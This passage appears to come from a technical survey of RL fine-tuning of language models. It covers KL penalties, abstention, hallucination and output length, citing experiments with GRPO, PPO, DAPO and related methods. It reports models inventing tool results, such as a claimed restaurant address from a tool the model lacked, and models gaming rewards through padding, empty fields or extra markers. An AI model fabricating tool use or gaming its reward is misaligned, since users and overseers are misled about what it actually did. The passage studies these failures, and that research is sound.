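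This doesn't explain why a model would stop abstaining on questions that have no answer. If such a question appeared in training with the usual reward, every response would earn 0, so the reward on that question alone would not favour answering over abstaining. In practice, maths training sets usually leave these questions out. For abstention to disappear, the habit of answering has to spread from solvable questions to unsolvable ones through shared parameters. As with instruction following, a KL penalty calculated only on the training questions restrains this spread indirectly at best.

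### Refusals after training on maths

Shi and colleagues looked for this spread in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition maths problems for 200 steps using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates advantages with a second network. They subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 from the reward. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

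The models were tested on 600 maths word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, 1,032 factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are, and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to make them unsolvable. One original problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The answer is 7. Without the starting number, 7 still fits, but so do 21 (from the list 18 to 52) and 37 (from 27 to 44). After standard training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

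On the word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of the problems after training. Before training, the four models' average refusal rates across the three tests were already low, between 0 and about 20%. The low rates may be partly due to the answer format, because only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box counted as a refusal. A model that explained what was missing but still put a number in the box was not counted as refusing.

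Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows refusal rates after training with and without the altered problems.

| Model | Word problems: standard | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: standard | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
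| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

β and all the other training settings stayed the same, so the new problems and the reward for refusing them caused the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up refusing nearly three times as many word problems as it had before any training. A stronger KL penalty could at best have preserved the original 30% refusal rate.

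The larger models must also have learned to recognise many of the unanswerable problems. If a model couldn't distinguish them from solvable ones, "I don't know" would be right 10% of the time. Its expected score from answering would be 0.9 times its accuracy on solvable problems, so refusing would score higher only if that accuracy were below 11%. The three larger models refused between 73% and 90% of the altered competition problems but still solved most grade-school ones.

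The smallest model learned much less when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data, but refused about 90% of the time when they made up 30%. It may have produced "I don't know" too rarely at 10% for training to reinforce it. A 1% share was not enough for any of the models.

The results on factual questions are less convincing than those on maths, because Shi and colleagues did not report how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on their test. On solvable maths, accuracy usually fell only slightly. On GSM8K it fell from 90% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 90% to 88% for Qwen2.5-7B, although all four models lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Some of the loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and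 found that about 13% had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

### Paying for abstention

Experiments in 2026 made finer adjustments to the reward for abstention and also measured unnecessary refusals. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples that included refusals, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On those questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned −1.

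The size of that last penalty affects how sure a model should be before it refuses. Let $q$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, $p$ the chance of answering correctly if it is answerable, and $k$ the cost of refusing an answerable question. If the model's explanations are correct, refusing pays when

$$q>\frac{p+k}{1+p+k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.5, the threshold is 33% when $k$ is 0, 50% when $k$ is 0.5 and 60% when $k$ is 1. Liang and colleagues trained a model with each of these penalties.

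| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with $k$ = 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Trained with $k$ = 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
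| Trained with $k$ = 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Introducing a penalty reduced both kinds of refusal, as the formula predicts. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 slightly increased refusals of unanswerable questions, which the formula doesn't explain.

Before training, the model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Its "I don't know" was therefore a poor guide to whether a question had an answer, so preserving this behaviour with a KL penalty would have had little value. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. The model could therefore already recognise many of these questions without any change to its weights, but it seldom refused them without the examples.

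As Liang and colleagues report, the final model preserved the starting model's performance on answerable questions. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 10 points more of the answerable ones right, so teaching the model to refuse left it substantially less accurate on them than it would otherwise have been.

Labelling questions as unanswerable doesn't help when a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the model's own attempts to identify these questions. They sampled 16 answers to each GSM8K problem during training. "I don't know" earned a reward if none of the 16 was correct and a penalty if at least one was.

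They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without this reward, keeping the rest of the training the same, including a KL coefficient of 0.05. Without the reward, the model answered 99.8% of the test questions and got 84.8% of those right. With it, the model answered 93.5% and got 90.2% of those right. The number of correct answers hardly changed, while wrong answers fell from 15.2% of all questions to 9.2%.

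The KL coefficient was 50 times the one Shi and colleagues used, yet the model still answered almost every question when trained without the abstention reward. The original Qwen2.5-7B already answered every question, so there were no refusals for the penalty to preserve, and the result isn't evidence that a strong penalty fails.

The full version of the method, which also rewarded the model for judging its own reasoning correctly, abstained on 6.2% of GSM8K questions. The model had failed to answer 82.6% of these correctly in 64 attempts, so most of the abstentions were reasonable. Although Huang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on GSM8K, the same model abstained on harder competition problems too, including 3.2% of those at the easiest level and 31.8% of those at the hardest.

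### Invented tools

Training on tool use can leave a similar gap. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tasks that always came with the tools needed to solve them, so the model never had to recognise that the right tool was missing. They tested whether it could do so with requests that each required one of 296 tools it didn't have. The model had no tools in one version of the test and a single irrelevant tool in the other.

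Even before the training, the model sometimes invented results. When asked to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant's address with a particular tool, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. The table compares rates of this behaviour across several ways of adding reasoning.

| Comparison | What changes | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after tool training | GRPO, with reasoning before each tool call | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
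| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after tool training | GRPO, without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | Nothing in the weights | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |

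Weak anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rises with distillation and with switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning, neither of which involves a KL penalty.

Yin and colleagues conclude from the two GRPO runs that the increase is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning. The runs had the same data, reward and settings, but the score on the tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45 in the run with reasoning and reached only 0.28 in the other. Per unit of improvement, the rate of invented tools in the first test still rose about twice as much with reasoning, so the larger improvement alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Comparing the runs at equal scores would be more reliable.

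In another run, Yin and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K alone, which involves no tools, and it still became more likely to invent tools. They also measured how similar the model's activations were before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on maths problems, but fell below 0.75 in some early and middle layers on tool requests. KL divergence could likewise be larger on tool requests, but this experiment didn't measure it, because it compared activations rather than output probabilities.

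The habit was hard to remove afterwards. Telling the tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given only reduced the rate in the first test from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced it to 55.8%, but the model's score on tasks it had the tools for fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### False claims and faulty reasoning steps

A model can also state falsehoods when the question has an answer and no tools are involved. In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), Li and Ng compared several reasoning models with ordinary chat models on tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time and R1 45.2%. The distilled models did far worse, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scoring 6.9%, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

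Only two of the six reasoning models in their main comparison, R1 and QwQ-32B, were themselves trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled from R1, so their very low scores are poor evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning or the KL penalty.

Some of the low scores may not reflect a lack of knowledge. In HaluEval, another of the tests, a model picks the factually correct answer from two, so random choices would score about 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and QwQ-32B 29.6%. Models that merely lacked the facts should do better, which suggests a problem with the format of their responses or a systematic preference for the false answer. The comparison also has an exception, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than its chat model GPT-4o on all three tests of truthfulness.

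Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and found that faulty reasoning steps caused most of R1's mistakes. They did not examine questions that R1 answered correctly and DeepSeek-V3 did not, so the sample can't show how often reasoning corrected an error.

They propose three reasons why an outcome reward would produce more false claims. One is that the gradient estimate is noisy. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the variance of the basic estimate is $(1-p)/p$ times the square of its average, which is 99 times when $p$ is 1%. Another is that the model must keep trying varied outputs to find correct ones, and many of the outputs it tries will be false. This reason is the least convincing of the three, because a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes several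 studies in which reinforcement learning made outputs less varied.

The third reason is that a model can assign so much probability to a wrong answer that it never samples a correct one. The outcome reward then provides no signal for changing the answer. A KL penalty could help by penalising the loss of alternatives that are still likely under the reference model.

Li and Ng's remedy was to reward accurate reasoning steps. They trained models with GRPO on 2,000 factual questions that take several steps to answer and 8,000 maths problems. For the factual questions, a separate model compared each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence earned 1 if the passages supported it, 0 if they were neutral and −1 if they contradicted it. Li and Ng added the average score to the reward for the final answer. They also reversed the training signal for false claims in successful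 answers, making them less probable, and for true claims in failed answers, making them more probable.

Training with a reward that depended on the truth of the model's reasoning, and a KL coefficient of only 0.001, raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4%, its HaluEval score from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its GSM8K accuracy from 65.2% to 89.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the same questions did worse on HaluEval throughout training. A model trained with a very weak KL penalty can therefore become more truthful with this kind of reward.

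### Factual recall in R1 and the order of training

DeepSeek's own results give little sign that reinforcement learning damaged factual recall. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero correctly answered 30.3% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts. Dev1, the fine-tuned model from the first stage of R1's training, scored 17.8%, and R1 recovered to 30.1% after the later stages.

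The score was lowest right after supervised fine-tuning, not after reinforcement learning. Because it counts only correct answers, the low score could reflect more mistakes or more refusals. R1's score recovered despite the weak KL penalty.

The combination of training stages may matter more than any single stage. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, whereas either stage alone tends to increase it. They contrast this with Li and Ng's finding that reasoning models often hallucinate more even after both stages, and treat the question as unsettled. For example, R1 went through both stages and matched R1-Zero on SimpleQA, but it was less truthful than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Ng's tests.

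R1 also seems more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to attempt an answer. On Abstain-QA, one of Liang and colleagues' tests, R1 refused 9.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 31.2% for DeepSeek-V3. It also refused fewer answerable questions and got more of them right (83.4% compared with 77.5%). Answering more often can therefore increase both correct answers and hallucinations in the same model.

### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

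Even without further training, a model can become more willing to answer when it reasons for longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search, varying how long each model reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

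Longer reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement in accuracy for most models, but it often changed the number of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was 25 percentage points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. The model had previously declined to answer 95.0% of the questions it newly got wrong.

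More reasoning can also reduce wrong answers. It did so by 4.4 points on SimpleQA for Grok-3 mini, a model from xAI. In 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model abstained instead of answering correctly.

This makes sense for obscure facts, since a model can't deduce someone's birthday by thinking harder. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights and no outside sources, more reasoning can't add information about the answer that the model doesn't already have. More reasoning can still make a guess seem better supported. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong answer. At the low reasoning setting, it abstained on the same question.

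Wrong answers also appeared earlier in the reasoning at higher effort settings. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned its eventual wrong answer 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. It then tended to repeat the answer, often with more invented details.

In these comparisons the weights stay the same, so weak anchoring can't directly explain why a model guesses more at a higher setting. It could have contributed during training, if the model learned to treat a long chain of thought as a reason to commit to an answer. Separating the two effects would require measuring refusals before and after reinforcement learning at equal reasoning lengths, under several values of β.

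## Longer reasoning and wordier answers

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought much longer, but its final answers gave little more than the result. Longer reasoning can help a model solve a problem, whereas padding in the answer wastes the reader's time, so the two need separate explanations. A KL penalty directly discourages length in some algorithms, but not in GRPO, which DeepSeek used. The largest measured changes in length came from the reward.

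### R1-Zero's growing chains of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Over the same run, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model checked its work more, tried more alternative approaches, and at one point suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The reward had no length term, so the growth must have come from longer attempts succeeding more often, a bias in the algorithm, or both.

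DeepSeek first capped outputs at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the cap at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. A cap acts as a length penalty, because a model that reaches it before stating an answer can't be marked correct. Raising the cap allowed some very long solutions to earn reward. DeepSeek reports no change in the KL coefficient at that step. If it replaced the reference model on schedule, the nearest replacements came at steps 8,000 and 8,400, so a new reference doesn't explain the jump either.

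Some of the extra reasoning is unnecessary. DeepSeek says that R1 writes less on simple problems than on complex ones but still overthinks some simple questions. That statement is about R1, but R1-Zero's training did no more to encourage brevity, since a correct answer earned the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 5,000.

Some self-correction also predated R1-Zero's training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. That comparison could hide a benefit of reflection, because a model probably reflects most on the questions it finds hardest.

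### How much of the reasoning is padding?

Training a model to write less can test whether its accuracy depends on long outputs. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, used the simplest length penalty, cutting off outputs that run too long. It reports outputs more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than all previous baselines. It attributes the accuracy losses in earlier attempts to poor optimisation, including biased advantage estimates and a loss of variety in the model's outputs.

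*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes performance worse. In a common version, a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earns $1-\gamma\ell$ and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO's normalisation makes γ hard to tune. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because the answers differ in length, and dividing by the rewards' standard deviation makes length the whole training signal, however small γ is. If some answers are wrong, correctness dominates the signal.

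In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supplemented the correctness reward with one that measures how much more predictable an answer becomes when the model is given the question. This second reward doesn't count tokens, but it favours short, specific answers because text that repeats earlier text is predictable with or without the question and so adds little. Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, averaged 602 tokens per output on five sets of maths problems after training with both rewards, compared with 763 after training with the correctness reward alone, and was slightly more accurate.

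They also asked GPT-4o to look for four habits in the outputs: backtracking, checking results, setting subgoals and working through cases. On average, each habit appeared in 43.0% of outputs with the extra reward and 43.4% without it. About a fifth of the text could therefore be removed without losing the habits people usually associate with careful reasoning.

### How a KL penalty can discourage length

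As noted earlier, a KL penalty subtracted from the reward adds up over an answer. Standard PPO works this way, so an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens has a total reward of

$$R(y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the divergence averages $d$ per token, writing another 1,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $1{,}000\,\beta d$. With $d$ = 0.01, the threshold is 1 percentage point at β = 0.001, 10 points at β = 0.01 and 50 points at β = 0.05. A conventional coefficient could therefore prevent long reasoning from developing, while the coefficient DeepSeek used would hardly affect it.

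The KL penalty on a response depends on how far the model diverges from the reference model, as well as on the response's length. A token that the reference model would have been equally likely to write adds nothing to the penalty on average, so predictable padding can add very little while an unusual line of reasoning adds a lot.

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss and commonly averages it over each answer's tokens, so extra length alone doesn't raise it. The penalty still discourages changes in length, as it does other changes in behaviour, because continuing where the reference model would usually have stopped increases the divergence.

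DeepSeek suggests that PPO's KL penalty, which is applied in the reward, "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so prevent it from growing. It does not measure this effect, and the size remains uncertain. A direct test would keep the algorithm and β fixed, move the penalty from the reward to the loss, and record the response lengths. Han and colleagues trained models with both PPO and GRPO, but the objectives they give keep the penalty out of the reward in both cases, so their results don't test this.

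### A bias towards long wrong answers

A different feature of GRPO can make outputs longer even when there is no KL penalty. The original objective divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. On a question the model solves half the time, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, which comes to −0.001 per token if the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.00025 if it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer wrong answer a quarter as strongly. Correct answers have an advantage of +1, so training encourages each token of the shorter one four times as strongly.

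Liu and colleagues conclude that dividing by response length favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. These pressures can cancel out. Suppose a model settles on a length before it is clear whether its attempt will succeed, and half its attempts succeed whatever their length. Half of its short attempts then gain 0.001 per token and half lose 0.001, and the gains and losses on long attempts also cancel. The bias appears once an attempt is going wrong, because every continuation then has a negative advantage and the longest has the smallest penalty per token.

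Wrong answers also tend to be longer before training, so penalising them ought to make a model's answers shorter. Han and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 200 maths questions and found that concise correct answers averaged 144 tokens, redundant correct answers 236, and wrong answers more than 400. Dividing by length weakens the pressure to shorten those wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew under both algorithms as the reward rose. They kept growing under ordinary GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks,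 the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

The KL coefficient was zero in both runs, so the KL penalty can't explain the difference. But Dr. GRPO removes two normalisations at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation based on wrong answers. It compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method that also spreads each answer's weight over its tokens. The version trained on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct answers.

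The bias can also occur in PPO. The standard PPO formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same bias for PPO. It also reports that the loss fell as outputs grew when a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was trained, and takes this as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. That inference is too strong, because when the loss is an average over tokens, longer outputs can make it smaller whatever caused them to lengthen.

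It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth came from this bias. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of each answer as a whole and does not divide by length. This could be shorthand for the original version, or DeepSeek could have changed the algorithm. Either way, the correction has become standard advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

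### Length with and without the KL penalty

Han and colleagues trained four small models on the same maths problems with the same small KL coefficient (β = 0.001), rewarding only correct answers. If weak anchoring by itself made outputs longer, all four models' outputs should tend to lengthen. The table gives average output length in tokens over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
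|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 825 | 930 | 763 |
| Qwen3-4B | 765 | 1,333 | 1,031 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 850 | 799 | 448 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1,097 | 1,573 | 1,866 |

GRPO shortened two models' outputs and lengthened the other two. The data, reward and coefficient were fixed, so the starting model must have determined whether outputs became shorter or longer. PPO produced longer outputs than GRPO for three of the four models. This is consistent with the length bias, because Han and colleagues used a version of PPO that divides by length and the Dr. GRPO version of GRPO, which does not. But PPO also estimates advantages differently, so the division may not fully explain the difference.

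They then removed the KL penalty from three of the Qwen3-1.7B runs. One used only the correctness reward, GRPO-O1 added a small bonus for answers shorter than the group's average, and SA-GRPO added the self-aligned reward.

| Algorithm | Length at β = 0.001 | Length at β = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 763 | 779 | +2% |
| GRPO-O1 | 572 | 634 | +11% |
| SA-GRPO | 602 | 560 | −7% |

Removing the penalty had no consistent effect on length, nor did it consistently move length away from the starting model's 825 tokens. Plain GRPO and GRPO-O1 ended closer to that figure without the penalty than with it, the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty had been holding length near its starting value.

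Han and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty let each model move further towards whatever dominated its reward, which was accuracy in the first two cases and concision in the third. Small changes in accuracy fit this account, and so do GRPO-O1's output lengths, which grew from 910 to 1,086 tokens on competition problems but shrank from 285 to 275 on GSM8K. But the table has only one figure for each setting, and a change of 2% could easily be chance.

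The choice of reward made a bigger difference. At β = 0.001, adding the bonus for brevity shortened plain GRPO's outputs by 25%, and at β = 0, adding the self-aligned reward shortened them by 28%. The experiment compared only a very weak penalty with none, in runs of 500 steps that capped outputs at 4,096 tokens. A coefficient of 0.05 might have had a larger effect. The experiment also applied the penalty in the loss, so it did not test the penalty on length that builds up when the KL penalty is in the reward.

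### A reward that pays for length

An incomplete reward can make outputs grow without limit. In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer fill-in-the-blank questions about agriculture, law and medicine. A correct answer earned 6 points. Only if the answer was correct could the reasoning earn up to 1 more point, based on the share of yes-or-no criteria it met. The criteria were written for each question, and a second model marked the reasoning against them.

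They also trained versions with parts of this reward removed, using the same data and training settings. The KL coefficient was zero in every run. The last column gives accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Reward | Length during training | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, plus checklist if the answer is correct | Fell, then grew steadily | 78.5% |
| Answer only | Fell, then levelled off | 75.9% |
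| Answer, plus checklist in all cases | Grew rapidly | 72.2% |
| Checklist only | Grew until memory ran out at about step 500 | 66.9% |

Longer outputs met the checklist's criteria more easily, so a model rewarded only for the checklist could score higher by writing more, even if its answer was wrong. Requiring a correct answer first removed most of this incentive. Outputs still grew under the full reward, but accuracy improved too.

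Without any KL penalty, output length levelled off under one reward and kept growing under another. A strong penalty might have slowed that growth, but the lack of an answer reward caused it.

### Wordiness in the final answer

None of these measurements separates the reasoning from the answer a user reads. Yuan and colleagues track the length of the whole response, and the penalty in *Think Dense, Not Long* applies to the whole output. Han and colleagues told their models to explain their reasoning before answering, so their length measurements include both. To find out whether answers have become wordier, researchers would need to count only the tokens after the reasoning ends.

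R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer, but DeepSeek says that the part after the reasoning contained only the final answer. A checker that looks for a correct result gives no credit for an explanation. R1-Zero's anchoring was very weak, so weak anchoring doesn't by itself make answers wordy.

DeepSeek wanted R1 to give fuller answers, so it trained the model on examples. To produce them, it gave DeepSeek-V3 chains of thought from R1-Zero and asked for a concise solution that showed the key steps. For very easy sums, it also gave DeepSeek-V3 sample answers to imitate, to keep the output concise. One sample answer to "what is 1 plus 2" opens with an offer to solve the problem step by step, restates the problem, writes out the addition and then gives the result under its own heading. This stage of training has no KL penalty, and a model fine-tuned on answers like this could learn to be wordy by imitation.

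Preference training may also make answers wordier. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen one over the other. If the chosen response is usually the longer one, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and reinforcement learning will then favour padding.

DeepSeek took several precautions against this when it trained R1's helpfulness reward on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The judge's instructions defined a good answer as helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses comparable across the dataset.

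Matching lengths across a dataset removes the simplest shortcut, but a reward model could still learn to score long answers higher for some kinds of question and short answers higher for others. DeepSeek trained the reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but set no explicit limit when using it, so it may have scored some answers longer than any in its training data. It scored only the final answer, so the length of the reasoning did not count towards the reward.

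A KL penalty has a clearer purpose here than in training on maths. Liu and colleagues explain that it keeps the model's output close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and they say this concern disappears when a program checks the answer. Suppose a model initially writes short and long versions of an answer equally often, and the long version receives 0.005 more reward. At the optimum, the model writes the long version 51% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.001. With a weak penalty, a slight bias towards length in the reward model could therefore make nearly every answer long.

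DeepSeek limited this risk by using the preference reward only in R1's last 400 training steps, because it had found that the model could learn to exploit the reward over more steps. Over that final stage of reinforcement learning, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Judges tend to favour longer answers, but DeepSeek used the version of the test that adjusts for length, so padding is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

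## Experiments that add or remove the KL penalty

Several research groups have each trained a model with and without a KL penalty, and their results seem to conflict. Removing the penalty improved one model's visual maths, made almost no difference to another's written maths, and caused a third model's training to collapse. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, so they give better evidence about lost abilities than about mixed languages, unreadable reasoning or fabrication.

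### DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made an influential case for training without a KL penalty. The team, from ByteDance and two universities, left the penalty out when they trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths. They point out that developers who train on human preferences want to adjust a model without moving it far from where it began. But a model learning to write long chains of thought can move a long way from its starting point, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

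They also avoid learned reward models, because models in training tend to exploit them, and instead use a rule that gives 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They don't present the use of a rule as a reason to drop the penalty, but Liu and colleagues do.

The claim that long reasoning requires a large change to the model is plausible. Yu and colleagues report that their model almost never checked its earlier steps at the start of training but clearly did so later. However, they track output length, reward and entropy, and do not report the KL divergence between the final model and the original.

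The argument also leaves out the size of the penalty's coefficient, β. Suppose a reference model checks its work in 1% of answers, and checking raises its chance of being right by 5 percentage points. For a model that can only choose whether to check, the optimum is to check in 3.4% of answers at β = 0.04 and in practically all of them at β = 0.001. A conventional coefficient could therefore prevent useful reasoning from developing, while a very small one would hardly interfere. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write long chains of thought with β = 0.001, although DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference model.

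*DAPO* keeps GRPO's clipping rule, which slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move. Yu and colleagues' upper limit lets a token's probability grow by a factor of up to 1.28 per batch, so a token that starts at 1% could approach certainty in 19 batches.

The claim that rules are hard to exploit holds better for final answers than for other things a program can check. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about videos of rooms and rewarded it for putting its observations and its answer between separate markers. The model sometimes left the observations blank and went straight to the answer. When they added a reward for length, it sometimes wrote extra pairs of markers instead of useful observations. Their training normally used a KL penalty,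 with β = 0.0001.

To avoid errors in reading formulas when checking answers, Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer was a whole number. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, which is 19. They also found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems.

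Even a perfect checker tests only the final answer, so a reliable reward doesn't justify removing the KL penalty's constraint on the language or style of the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues tested only maths, so their experiment doesn't show whether removing the KL penalty harmed anything else. Their final model scored 50% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, compared with 30% for their basic GRPO run. They list the score after each of five changes to the algorithm, but removing the KL penalty is not one of them, so we can't tell how much the removal contributed to the gain.

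They did notice gibberish and repetition in very long outputs. They think these patterns persisted because GRPO gives less weight to each token in a long answer. Giving all tokens equal weight raised the AIME score by only one point, but it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. They did not measure how much gibberish remained.

### Faster learning and later decline in a vision-language model

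In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images and text. They used GRPO on 20,000 questions about geometry, charts, science and other subjects, sampling eight answers per question. They do not state β for the run with the usual penalty or how many steps the runs lasted.

The model trained without the penalty learned faster and, for most of training, scored higher on MathVista, a test of maths problems with images. Its score later began to fall, while the other model's kept rising. The model with the penalty also did consistently better on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues conclude that removing the penalty made the model forget earlier knowledge, which eventually damaged its reasoning.

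They also tried a penalty that varies with difficulty. If $d$ is the share of the eight sampled answers that are wrong, the coefficient for a correct answer becomes

$$\beta\left(1-e^{\,e(d-1)}\right).$$

Wrong answers always receive the full penalty. Each correct answer receives 74% of it when half of the eight answers are correct, and 29% when only one is. The model can therefore move further from the reference on problems it currently rarely solves, while the penalty stays close to full strength on easy ones.

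| Test | Before training | Usual penalty | No penalty | Variable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, overall | 57.8% | 60.5% | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| Statistical reasoning | 73.8% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 80.1% |
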